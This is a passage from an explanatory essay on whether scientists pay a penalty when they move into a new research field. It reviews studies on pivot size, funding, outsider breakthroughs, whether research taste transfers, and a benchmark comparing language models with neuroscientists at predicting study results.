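Because the usual measure looks back only three years, the pivot size of a newcomer's papers soon falls. Suppose a researcher publishes four papers a year in one field for ten years and then moves completely to another, where she keeps publishing four a year. The two fields have no journals in common, and all her papers have equally long reference lists. The table shows the pivot size of her papers in the new field if only papers from earlier calendar years count as her past work:

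| Year in the new field | Pivot size, looking back three years | Pivot size, counting all earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.29 |

On the three-year measure, she no longer counts as pivoting by the fourth year. If the penalty is 5 points over the full scale, she would expect to lose 5 points in the first year, 2.8 in the second and 0.6 in the third.

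Staying longer in a field spreads the loss from entering it over more papers. Someone who moved to a completely different field every three years would have an average pivot size of about 0.55 and lose nearly 3 points on a typical paper. Someone who moved every ten years would have an average of about 0.17 and lose less than 1 point.

However, this arithmetic assumes that newcomers have caught up once their pivot size reaches zero, which the measure can't confirm. A newcomer's fourth-year paper gets the same pivot size as a paper by somebody who has worked in the field for decades. If the newcomer's paper still does worse, the analysis counts that as a weak result for a small pivot, and moving sets researchers back more than the pivot penalty suggests.

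Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when they counted all of a researcher's earlier work, a measure on which the researcher in the example still has a pivot size of 0.55 in her sixth year. This doesn't show that the harm lasts, because papers from the year of a move score highest on either measure and could produce a penalty by themselves. A more informative test would take papers with a three-year pivot size near zero and compare those by researchers who had worked in other fields earlier in their careers with those by researchers who never had. Any gap would be an estimate of the lasting harm, although people who move may differ from those who don't.

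There are some signs that people recover, such as the later citation records of the physicists whom Yu and colleagues followed and the publication records of doctoral students who had switched subjects. *Intellectual Mobility Frictions* (2025), a working paper from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, also describes repeated findings that inventors with experience in several technological fields are more likely to produce the most valuable inventions. Patents with large pivots do worse on average, but an inventor may do badly at first in each new field and later benefit from knowing several. Selection could also explain the advantage, because companies may assign their best people to several areas, and an inventor who fails in a second field may never get enough patents there to count as experienced in it.

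### Fast-moving fields

How quickly a field changes could affect the penalty, but the effect depends on whether the home field or the target field is changing.

If the home field changes quickly, staying there becomes less valuable. In the invented example, an unsupported researcher has a hit rate of 6.5% after a small pivot and 3.5% after a large one. If an upheaval makes much of the old work obsolete and cuts the small-pivot rate to 3%, the large pivot becomes the better choice, even though the new field is no easier to enter.

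Something like this may explain why Bao and colleagues found that larger pivots did better, not worse, in machine learning after 2012. But the researchers they studied mostly stayed within machine learning, so we can infer little from the result about people who enter a fast-moving field from outside.

Newcomers may have less to learn if the target field is new or changing quickly. Jones's burden of knowledge suggests this, since a field with a short history has accumulated less to learn. But people already in a fast-moving field hear about results and failed approaches before anyone publishes them, and a newcomer who spends two years reading may find that much of what they read is out of date.

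Papers on COVID-19 had more impact overall, but even on this new topic, researchers who came from more distant fields did worse. A newcomer to a young field should therefore ask which older fields it draws on, because someone who knows one of them may be less of an outsider than the field's age suggests.

### Funding

The larger a paper's pivot, the less likely it is to have grant support. Hill and colleagues found this pattern in papers from 2020, using records from more than 600 funders and papers' acknowledgements to identify grants. The share of papers with grants fell more sharply with pivot size among COVID-19 papers, which were also less likely than other papers to acknowledge a funder at every pivot size. Their explanation is that grants usually support a specific research agenda, so work that departs far from it tends to go ahead without one.

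The penalty for large pivots appears both among papers that acknowledge a grant and among those that don't, so funding differences alone are unlikely to explain it.

The test is crude, though, because it only separates papers with a grant from papers without one, regardless of the grant's size, length or purpose. One chemist might use the last few months of a grant for a side project in biology, while another might have five years of funding to learn biology properly. Both chemists' papers would count as funded. The result shows that ordinary grants don't remove the penalty, but not whether a long grant intended for a change of field would reduce it.

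Scientists also tend to avoid large pivots even when substantial grants are available for particular topics, according to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, which cites a 2020 study by Myers. This fits with scientists expecting a large penalty for moving, but it doesn't show that they are right. They may also dislike leaving subjects they enjoy, or doubt that the money will last.

Companies may face a similar problem. *Intellectual Mobility Frictions* proposes that firms must pay more to have inventors work in a field where they have never invented anything, and that this is one reason the share of inventors with experience in several fields seems to be falling. If so, firms may underuse these inventors despite their advantage, because the cost comes when the inventor moves and any valuable inventions come later.

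### Retraining

Full-time retraining might flatten the slope more than ordinary funding does, because it gives newcomers time to learn and people to learn from. The admissions study doesn't test this directly. It measures how far applicants have moved from their most recent degree, so its switchers are people who didn't first retrain by taking a degree in the new field. An economics graduate who takes a master's in chemistry before applying for a chemistry doctorate doesn't count as a switcher.

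One of its results has some bearing on preparation. At any given time, enrolled students who already had a master's degree were graduating at a rate about 19% higher than those without one (plausibly 5% to 36%), after adjusting for grades, pivot distance and other characteristics. This doesn't show that a degree in the new subject makes up for switching, because the master's degrees were in various subjects and some students may have finished sooner by skipping courses. Having a master's didn't clearly improve the chance of admission.

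A fellowship that pays an established scientist to retrain would be a closer test. Its winners would probably do better than other newcomers even without the fellowship, because selection committees choose promising people. A fair evaluation would compare applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one, and follow both groups for at least five years. It would also need to include people who left research, since a fellowship might help by keeping newcomers in the field long enough to become good at it.

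### How the conditions compare

| Condition | Effect on level or slope | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger team | Higher level, with a penalty in both large and small teams | Moderate: a very large sample, but only from 2020 and scored by journal |
| New co-authors | Higher level, with a penalty whether or not a team has them | Moderate, but specialists and fellow newcomers count alike |
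| Specialist co-authors from the target field | Smaller average pivot for the team, with an unknown effect on the slope | Weak and indirect |
| Recommender from the target field | Higher level and probably a flatter slope | Weak for the slope, and only about doctoral admissions |
| Staying in the new field | Spreads the cost of entry over more papers | Strong as arithmetic, weak on whether newcomers fully catch up |
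| Upheaval in the home field | Slope reversed in machine learning after 2012 | Weak: one field, and mostly fairly small moves |
| Important new topic | Higher level, with a penalty remaining | Moderate for COVID-19, unknown for other topics |
| Ordinary research grant | Penalty remains with or without a grant | Moderate |
| Long grant or retraining fellowship | Unknown, though a flatter slope is plausible | Very weak |

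## Why do outsiders sometimes make the breakthroughs?

Outsiders sometimes make breakthroughs because they know a method that a field's specialists don't, and because many of them try. Both reasons can hold even if the typical outsider does poorly, so famous successes by newcomers are compatible with a pivot penalty. Some of the evidence in favour of outsiders also doesn't measure changes of research direction.

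*Adapting to LLMs* (2025) traces the idea that outsiders have an advantage to Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientific revolutions tend to begin outside a field's dominant groups, and to Pierre Bourdieu, who expected people with little standing in a field to be the most ready to challenge it. Outsiders may also benefit from not being bound by a field's conventions.

### Problems that insiders couldn't solve

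In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to determine longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board judging the entries, insisted that only astronomy could provide the answer. The practical solution was a clock. Its builder, John Harrison, was an unknown carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire who was an outsider to astronomy but knew a great deal about clocks.

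*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied a modern version of the longitude prize. InnoCentive, an online company, posts research problems for firms, most of which have already tried to solve them in their own laboratories. Anyone can enter, and the firms judge the entries without knowing who sent them. The study covered 166 problems, for which 993 people submitted solutions. The firms considered 49 of the problems solved.

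Jeppesen and Lakhani asked the entrants how far the problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Among the 320 who gave complete answers, each step away from the entrant's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This estimate adjusts for how much time entrants spent and which problems they chose to attempt.

The result is fragile because only 39 of the 320 won, and the estimate of 3.3% is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The average distance was 2.9, so most entrants were working fairly close to their own fields. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that distance would become a disadvantage at greater distances, where people probably don't enter.

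Some distance might help in these contests because, if a firm's specialists have already failed, another specialist with the same methods may well fail too. Most winners (72.5%) also based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. In one case, a protein crystallographer (someone who works out the structure of proteins) solved a toxicology problem using methods common in her own field. If she had written a paper about it, she might have cited much the same journals as usual, which would have made it a small pivot.

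### Publishing for a distant audience

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) is the largest study in favour of outsiders. It covered 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. A statistical model learned which keywords, and which cited journals, tend to appear together, and predicted the next year's combinations. Given a real combination of biomedical keywords and a random one, it could identify the real one about 98% of the time. The study rated a paper as more surprising when the model gave its combination a lower probability.

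Shi and Evans count a paper as a hit if it is among the 10% most cited of its year, a looser definition than the top 5% for a field and year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising mix of cited journals were about four times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Among those whose keywords were also highly surprising, nearly half were hits.

They then looked at where the authors came from. Their measure of what they call an expedition is the distance between the journals in which a paper's authors have published and the journal in which the new paper appears:

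**expedition novelty = average of (1 − θᵢ · θᵥ)**

Here *θᵥ* describes the new paper's journal as a list of probabilities, one for each field, and *θᵢ* does the same for one of the authors' past journals. The average covers all those past journals. Papers from the longest expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. The length of the expedition predicted hits better than the variety in the authors' careers or in the team's backgrounds. Shi and Evans conclude that the most surprising successes usually come from scientists who take an unfamiliar approach to a problem that a distant audience already cares about.

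This result doesn't necessarily contradict the pivot penalty, because the two studies measure different things. Pivot size depends on which journals a paper cites, while expedition novelty depends on which journal publishes it. If a statistician applies a familiar method to a medical problem and publishes in a medical journal, the paper scores high on expedition novelty but may be only a modest pivot.

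The expedition formula may also give high novelty scores to papers in prestigious general journals. Suppose there are ten fields, and a biologist has always published in a journal that belongs entirely to one of them. Another paper in that journal has an expedition novelty of 0. A paper in a general journal spread evenly over all ten fields has a novelty of 0.9, even if its subject is the same. Papers in leading general journals attract many citations, so expeditions would be associated with hits even if nobody had changed direction.

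It isn't clear how much of the result this explains, but it fits two of the study's other findings. The link was even stronger in the physics data, which come from just 12 journals. These include *Physical Review Letters* and *Reviews of Modern Physics*, which are highly cited and cover the whole subject. There was no significant link among patents, which have no equivalent of a general journal. Shi and Evans instead attribute the patent result to inventors searching so widely that a long expedition no longer sets an invention apart.

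Their definition of a hit also doesn't adjust for field. A researcher who moves from a field where people cite sparingly to one where they cite heavily may get more citations just because of the move.

Unpublished failures are a less convincing explanation. The longest expeditions have a hit rate of about 35%. A third of the preprints that made the largest pivots never reached a journal. If the same share of these expeditions went unpublished, their hit rate would fall to about 23%, still more than twice the average.

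*Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* also reports a benefit from distance, but for research that combines distant disciplines, whether or not the researchers have changed fields. Shi and Evans don't claim to have shown that expeditions cause advances, and they call for experiments to test this.

### After a leading scientist dies

The best causal evidence that fields benefit from outsiders comes from a natural experiment, the deaths of eminent life scientists who were still active in research. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 such deaths between 1975 and 2003. It used software that finds articles on similar topics to define 3,076 narrow subfields around the scientists' recent papers, and compared these with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

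After a death, papers in the subfield by the scientist's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and after five years this had made up for the collaborators' decline. The additional papers were disproportionately good ones, at least by citations:

| Long-run citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
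| Bottom quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| Second quarter | +1% (could be chance) |
| Third quarter | +3% (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield, though few of them were new to science. Azoulay and colleagues had expected the dead scientist's competitors to take over. The outsiders worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on other literature. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited some didn't rise.

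Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders didn't enter earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Few of the 452 eminent scientists were in a position to keep them out directly, since only three sat on the main government grant panels in their last five years and only three edited journals. Entry rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists, but by only about 4%, which could be chance, after the deaths of the others. They also found signs that entry was weaker where the dead scientist's collaborators held positions of influence, though these comparisons are less conclusive.

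These findings are consistent with the pivot penalty, because the subfields are so tiny that many of the entrants may have made quite small pivots. The average subfield contained only 76 papers at the time of the death. One consists of work related to a single paper on how yeast forms spores, so a yeast biologist who had always studied other aspects of yeast would count as an outsider.

The study also measures effects on the subfield rather than on the people who entered it. An entrant's paper might be excellent for the subfield and still do worse than the papers that person would have written in their original field. The entrants also chose to enter, and researchers with nothing useful to offer presumably stayed away.

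### Physicists in molecular biology

Molecular biology is probably the most famous example of a field shaped by outsiders. Max Delbrück began as a theoretical physicist and then turned to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. He chose them as a physicist would, picking the simplest system that might reveal how the rest worked. *Deep Reads*, a list of recommended books, describes him as treating the phage as the "atom of biology" and rates his influence on the modern subject very highly. Francis Crick, who also trained in physics, worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, a biologist by training.

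Such careers are weak evidence about the average switcher. Jeppesen and Lakhani cite older studies of medicine, molecular biology and protein crystallography, in which the scientists behind major innovations tended to be marginal to the field. Studies of this kind start with successes, so we can't use them to count the physicists who tried biology and achieved nothing.

A new field also has hardly any insiders to make its discoveries. When molecular biology began, there were no molecular biologists, so its pioneers had to come from other fields.

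The pivot study would miss much of what outsiders achieve. Its usual measure compares a paper with the researcher's previous three years of work, so if a physicist moves to biology for good and makes a great discovery in the sixth year, the discovery counts as a success for small pivots.

### Who makes the breakthroughs, and who benefits

The average result of a large pivot matters most to someone deciding whether to make one. At the hit rates Hill and colleagues found, about 22 of every 1,000 papers with the largest pivots are hits, compared with about 74 of every 1,000 with the smallest.

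The share of breakthroughs that come from newcomers is a separate matter, because it also depends on how many newcomers there are. The table keeps the same two hit rates and changes only the mix of papers:

| Type of field | Papers by newcomers | Papers by insiders | Hits by newcomers | Hits by insiders | Newcomers' share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 22 | 74 | 23% |
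| Established field | 100 | 1,900 | 2 | 141 | 2% |
| New field | 1,900 | 100 | 42 | 7 | 85% |

In the new field, newcomers produce most of the hits, although each of their papers is less than a third as likely to be a hit. Outsiders did build that field, but a young scientist would be wrong to conclude from this that outsiders do better.

How much a field gains from newcomers depends on what would have happened without them. Specialists often work on the same problems at the same time, so if one doesn't find an answer, another soon will. Suppose each of the 74 insider hits brings a result forward by one year, or 74 years in total. Suppose 20 of the newcomers' 22 hits do the same, and the other two each bring forward by 30 years an idea that no specialist was close to. The newcomers' total is then 80 years, so the field gains more from them, and their two exceptional papers are the ones people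 remember.

These numbers are invented, and no study discussed here measures how long a field would have waited for a result. Azoulay and colleagues come closest, because they compare subfields that outsiders entered in larger numbers with similar subfields where this didn't happen. Their results make it plausible that outsiders really benefit a field, at least when they come from nearby areas.

### Is a large pivot a gamble worth taking?

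Large pivots are even rarer among the most highly cited papers than among ordinary hits. If success is measured in citations, this is clear evidence against the common defense that large pivots usually fail but occasionally succeed spectacularly.

The claim could still be true for kinds of importance that citations miss. Prizes are one way to check, since expert committees award them, often decades later. Shi and Evans found that papers by Nobel laureates in medicine combined keywords in unusual ways but cited a less surprising mix of journals than average. They suggest that prize committees belong to disciplines and undervalue work that crosses between them. They may be right, but the prize evidence still doesn't support the case for large pivots. Patent values don't support it either, since investors value large-pivot patents less.

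The top-citation result refutes the claim when breakthroughs are measured by citations. A broader version is possible but unsupported. Two papers in a thousand could transform a field in ways that citations, prizes and share prices don't reflect. Anyone who relies on this possibility needs another way to recognise such papers, which a list of famous outsiders doesn't provide.

Hill and colleagues' averages may also be the wrong guide for a particular person, because they include both researchers who have a specific method and a specific problem it might solve and researchers who merely want a change. The first group is probably in a better position. In the contests, the expeditions and the subfields that had lost a leading scientist, the successful outsiders mostly brought something from elsewhere to a problem that the field already recognised.

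### Who pays for the failures?

An organisation that needs only one good answer can reasonably want outsiders to try, even when each of them will probably fail. If *n* people try independently and each has a chance *p* of succeeding, then:

**chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose a field's standard approach has a 40% chance of being able to solve a problem, and that if it can, each specialist has a 50% chance of making it work. Each specialist then has a 20% chance overall. Ten specialists have only about a 40% chance that at least one will succeed, and adding more hardly helps, because they all fail if the approach is wrong. If each outsider has a 2% chance but tries something different, fifty outsiders have a 64% chance that at least one will succeed.

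The sponsor does better with the fifty outsiders, provided that failures cost it little, but each outsider still has a 2% chance. The interests of sponsors and entrants differed in the same way on InnoCentive. Problems attracted about ten submissions on average, and entrants spent about 43 hours on each, yet fewer than one submission in twenty won. The entrants, not the firms, lost the time spent on the others. Jeppesen and Lakhani describe any one marginal person's chance of winning as "extremely low".

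Like a contest sponsor, a scientific field can build on the best work and ignore most of the rest. But failure does more harm in science. A contest entrant loses about a week and keeps their job, whereas a scientist who changes fields may lose several years, along with the work they would have done in their old field. Funders and colleagues in the new field also spend money and time on newcomers who don't succeed.

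Contest entrants also have the advantage of working on a problem that someone else has chosen and defined. InnoCentive's staff help each firm write a two- or three-page statement that explains the problem in terms outsiders can follow and specifies what counts as a solution. A scientist who enters a new field usually has to decide alone which problems are worth solving and how to recognise success.

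## Does research taste carry over from one field to another?

Research taste is judgment about which problems are worth working on, which approaches will succeed and when to stop. If it carries over between fields, an experienced scientist could partly make up for missing knowledge by choosing better projects than a beginner would. Skill at designing experiments seems to carry over, at least to neighbouring fields. Judgment about which approaches will work depends much more on knowing the field. There is hardly any evidence about whether a sense of which problems are important carries over.

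### Four kinds of judgment

Research taste covers several abilities, and a researcher can have some without the others. Suppose a chemist wants to build a better battery. She has to judge whether a cheaper battery would matter more than a longer-lasting one. She has to predict which of several materials is likely to work, and design experiments whose results could change her mind about a material. After a year of disappointing results, she has to decide whether to stop.

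Citation data can't separate these abilities, because a hit usually requires several of them at once. Suppose half of the problems a scientist chooses matter to other researchers, 40% of her approaches work, and 40% of her experiments are convincing. If these chances are independent, her hit rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8%. Suppose it then falls to 4% when she moves to another field. Her citation record would look the same whichever of the three rates had halved.

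Citations are even less useful for studying when researchers abandon projects, because those projects usually leave no paper. The timing matters because a scientist who drops bad ideas after two months has more time for good ones than a colleague who takes two years.

A long record of highly cited papers doesn't prove that someone has portable taste either. The record may also reflect technical skill, talented students or a well-funded laboratory. If all the papers are in one field, the record can't show how the person would choose problems in another. Experiments in which scientists from different fields do the same task are more informative.

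### Designing an experiment

In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, the closest experiment of this kind, Schunn and Anderson (1999) gave the same research problem to three groups: four psychology professors who specialised in memory, six professors of social or developmental psychology who had done little or no memory research, and 30 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. The two groups of professors had published about equally often, but the memory specialists averaged 20 publications on memory and the others averaged 1.5.

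The problem concerned the spacing effect, which is that people remember material better if they spread out their study of it. Participants read about two possible explanations:

- Memories become linked to the surroundings and mood in which people study, and these change over time. Spaced study therefore links the material to a wider range of contexts, one of which is more likely to match the context of the test.
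- The mind estimates how long it will need a memory from the gaps between encounters with the material, and forgets more slowly when the gaps are long.

Participants had up to 40 minutes to find out whether either explanation was right, using a simulated laboratory on a computer. They could vary six things, including the time between study sessions and the type of memory test. For each experiment, they chose the settings and predicted the results, then saw results from a mathematical model of memory. They could run as many experiments as they had time for.

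Schunn and Anderson predicted that the two groups of professors would share general skills, such as testing the theories in question, and would differ only in skills that required knowledge of memory research. The results mostly fit this prediction. The table splits the undergraduates at the median of their scores on a mathematics admission test:

| | Memory specialists | Other psychologists | Undergraduates, higher maths scores | Undergraduates, lower maths scores |
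|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking general rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Relied only on opinion to judge at least one theory | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Correct conclusions about the effect of each variable | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Ran an experiment in which nearly everyone would score very high or very low | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
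| Average number of experiments | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The first three rows show general skills that the professors shared and many students lacked. Professors from outside memory research were also about as good as the specialists at spotting interactions (where one variable's effect depends on another) and at ignoring random noise. Students with higher maths scores did only slightly better overall on the general skills, so the professors' advantage probably came more from training than from general reasoning ability.

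Other skills didn't carry over. The specialists were more likely to vary the type of memory test, because they knew that many effects in memory research depend on it. They also always chose study gaps and test delays in the same range, where one of the theories made an important prediction, while everyone else often didn't. On a combined score for these specialised skills, the other psychologists did no better than the undergraduates.

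All four specialists worked out that the theory about changing contexts was wrong, but far fewer of the other participants did. Good general method was therefore not enough to reach the right answer reliably. The specialists may also have needed fewer experiments, although the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance. Two extra experiments take only minutes on a computer, but they would add half a year in a real laboratory if each took three months.

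Ten professors are too few to show that the two groups were equally good at the general skills. But both scored near the top of the scale and far above the students, so the professors from outside memory research fairly clearly kept much of their skill.

It is less clear how far this result extends to larger moves, because all ten professors were psychologists trained to run experiments on people. Schunn and Anderson note that cognitive and social psychologists attend different conferences and publish in different core journals. A move between the two areas could therefore count as a large pivot, even though the researcher's experimental training would still apply.

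The experiment also didn't test how scientists develop research questions or propose theories, which is the part of taste that people usually have in mind when they praise a scientist's judgment. Schunn and Anderson chose the question, supplied both theories and listed the variables, and they acknowledge this limitation. Outsiders did reasonably well in both the experiment and the InnoCentive contests, but in both they were solving a problem that someone else had picked.

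### Logical plans that wouldn't work

An earlier experiment by Schraagen (1993), which Schunn and Anderson describe, separates designing a test from predicting what will work. Participants had to plan a study of how Coca-Cola tastes to people compared with Pepsi and another brand. They were professors who specialised in the psychology of the senses, professors and graduate students from other areas of psychology, and undergraduates.

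Both groups of professors approached the task more systematically than the students. They worked out what the problem required, chose a general type of study, filled in the details and ran through the study in their heads. But other specialists rated the specialists' plans much higher than those of professors from other areas, whose plans were logical but had practical problems that made them unlikely to work.

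A newcomer could have the same trouble in any field. For example, a logically sound plan for a tasting study might fail because participants try twenty drinks in a row and their sense of taste dulls after a few. A specialist could point out the mistake in five minutes, but a newcomer couldn't find it by checking the plan's logic.

The raters came from the specialists' own field, so they may have preferred plans that looked familiar. Participants also never saw results, and Schunn and Anderson suggest that even a little feedback might have helped the professors from other areas improve their plans. But in their own experiment, where participants did get feedback, the memory specialists still did best overall.

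### Larger distances

Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) compared people whose fields were further apart. According to Schunn and Anderson, participants imagined that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop production after several poor years. The participants were political scientists who studied the Soviet Union, political scientists who studied another area (such as Latin America), chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

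| Group | Time spent working out the problem | Solutions | Supporting arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet specialists | Long | Few and abstract | Long chains |
| Other political scientists | Long | Few and abstract | Short chains |
| Chemists | Short | Many and concrete | Short chains |
| Undergraduates | Short | Many and concrete | Short chains |

The political scientists from other areas kept their general approach but couldn't support their solutions in the same depth. The chemists, despite their research experience, performed like the students.

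This suggests that less skill carries over when fields are further apart, but the task was a poor test of the chemists' scientific judgment because they had to propose a policy and had nothing to measure or test. They might have done much better on an unfamiliar problem in biology.

Far transfer is the use of a skill in a setting very different from the one where someone learned it. According to one theory that Schunn and Anderson cite, a skill carries over to the extent that the old and new tasks share mental steps. But a skill can also fail to carry over because it requires knowledge specific to the setting.

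Their example is the rule that scientists should investigate surprising results. The rule is useful in every science, but nobody can follow it without knowing what to expect. A physicist who moves to biology may still have the habit of pursuing anomalies but be unable to tell which results would surprise a biologist. She may spend months on something that specialists explained long ago and overlook a result that contradicts what they believe. Similarly, research on mathematics found that people's success with general problem-solving advice depended on how well they knew the mathematics involved.

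If the physicist lacks only knowledge of the new field, her taste should recover as she learns. She might even overtake a beginner who has learned the same facts but never acquired the habit. The experiments can't confirm this, because none followed people long enough to see them learn a new field.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reviews evidence that experts' judgment can become much worse outside the area where they formed it, sometimes worse than simple statistical formulas. Experts who don't notice that they have left that area may trust mental shortcuts that no longer apply.

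### Judging other people's ideas

Newcomers also have to judge which ideas are promising. Boudreau and colleagues tested how this judgment changes with distance from a researcher's own field by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition received 150 proposals for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 medical researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, without seeing the authors' names, from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on patients, care or research.

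The team measured the distance between a reviewer and a proposal with the same cosine formula as pivot size, but with medical subject keywords instead of journals. When they ranked the pairs by distance, scores rose by about one point from the closest pairs to the most distant. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so the difference can't have come from distant reviewers receiving better proposals.

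Specialists were probably harsher because they saw more flaws. If they had marked down close rivals out of self-interest, the lowest scores should have gone mostly to their closest rivals, but scores changed gradually across the whole range of closeness. A separate study of peer reviewers that Krisch describes in *Tough Crowd* also found that the harshest criticism often came from those who knew the field best.

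A newcomer will therefore tend to find a field's ideas more promising than a specialist would. If he overrated every idea by one point, he would still rank them correctly and could choose the best one, though he would be slow to reject bad ones. But distance from the field seems to affect the ranking too. Boudreau and colleagues ranked 150 proposals using the scores of all their reviewers, then again using only the scores of the reviewers closest to each proposal. A proposal's place differed by 32 on average between the two rankings, compared with about 50 for two random orderings.

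Some of that movement is ordinary disagreement between individual reviewers, which was large in this competition. Boudreau and colleagues therefore adjusted the specialists' scores for how generously each reviewer marked. Among the best proposals, the adjusted ranking was even further from the ranking by all reviewers. They take this as a sign that specialists can detect subtle differences between strong ideas. They may be right, but they had no measure of the proposals' actual quality, so the experiment doesn't show that the specialists' ranking was better.

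Distant reviewers were more generous in general, but the team found no sign that they treated novel proposals any differently than close reviewers did. The team measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs in each proposal that had never appeared together in a medical database. Reviewers preferred a little novelty to none, but gave lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals.

All the reviewers were accomplished medical researchers at one institution, so even the most distant worked fairly close to the proposals' topics. Boudreau and colleagues compare the distances to those between subfields. A physicist might have judged the same proposals even more generously, or might not have known how to judge them.

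### Whether the closest reviewers choose better

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) tests whether specialists choose better projects by looking at what happened to the projects proposed in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), covers almost 100,000 applications and counts a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

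Li also needed to measure the quality of rejected applications. Applicants for these grants often submit research that is nearly finished, so she searched for papers they published soon afterward with titles and abstracts similar to the application's, and counted their citations. She included only papers that appeared too early for the grant to have affected them.

Applicants whose work reviewers have cited may simply be better scientists. To account for this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members.

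A simple model in the draft explains how specialists could be both better judges and more biased. Suppose the committee should fund an application if its expected quality is above some threshold, *U*. A reviewer who works in the same area gets an extra personal benefit, *B*, when the committee funds it, and so recommends it whenever:

**expected quality > U − B**

If *U* is 60 and *B* is 5, the reviewer recommends any application in the same area that scores above 55. The reviewer is biased towards these applications but also judges their quality more accurately, so the committee may still make better decisions by listening. If *B* is large enough, the committee learns nothing from the advice, because the reviewer would recommend almost anything.

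Li found both effects. In the draft, each additional permanent member from the applicant's area raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a moderate improvement in the application's quality. But the committees were better at recognising good work when a permanent member knew the area, and this benefit outweighed the bias. Without the influence of the closest reviewers, the quality of funded research would fall by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

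The NIH reviewers favoured work close to their own, which is the opposite of the bias Boudreau and colleagues found. The NIH committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications together, whereas the medical school's reviewers worked alone and didn't know the applicants' names. Li measured how close reviewers were to the applicants, while Boudreau and colleagues measured how close they were to the ideas proposed. Specialists could well be harsher about a proposal's details and still want more money for their own area.

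The 3% fall comes from comparing close specialists with slightly less close ones. Each NIH committee covers a particular theme, so even the reviewers who weren't close to an applicant knew the general area. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much worse a newcomer's judgment would be.

The bias also matters to people who change fields. Li's draft quotes an NIH reviewer who, in a guide for applicants, described the attitude of a committee member in neurotoxicology: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". Part of what scientists call taste may be a preference for the kind of work they already do. In a new field, this preference could draw them towards problems that resemble their old ones. Sometimes that is useful, as it was for the crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem with her usual methods, but a problem that suits a newcomer's methods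 may not matter to the field.

### Predicting results

Predicting how an experiment will turn out is easier to score than judging importance, because there is a right answer. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. For each abstract, they wrote a second version with a different result that still made sense. Participants had to choose the real version from each pair, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

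The 171 neuroscientists who took part were right 63.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 66.2% when Luo and colleagues counted only the fifth of answers for which participants rated their own expertise highest. Knowing the topic better added less than three percentage points, although self-ratings are a rough measure of expertise.

This makes specialist taste look less valuable than the tasting study did. If even the most expert neuroscientists can barely predict results in their own subject, a newcomer has less to catch up on. But all the participants had a background in neuroscience, so the study can't show how much of their ability depends on knowing the field. A score of 60% from chemists would mean that most of it is general, while 50% would mean that none of it is.

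Large language models averaged 81.4% on the same test, and every model beat the human average. The models dated from early 2024 or before, and some were quite small. They did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the result, so they were also using information about the background and methods. Luo and colleagues gave one model extra training on two decades of neuroscience articles, and its score improved, so more exposure to the field helped even a general-purpose model.

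The models' success also raises doubts about what the test measures. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards still did very well on BrainBench. These models had learned statistical patterns in text that no scientist could comfortably read. Different questions were also difficult for the models and for the neuroscientists. The correlation in difficulty was only 0.15 between a model and the neuroscientists, compared with 0.75 between two models.

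Choosing a research project is harder than the BrainBench task. Every abstract in the test described a study that someone had thought worth doing, finished and published. A chemist choosing a project has to predict whether her material will work at all, and most of the failures never become abstracts. BrainBench is therefore good evidence about predicting the direction of a published result, but much weaker evidence about picking an approach.

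### When to trust an intuition

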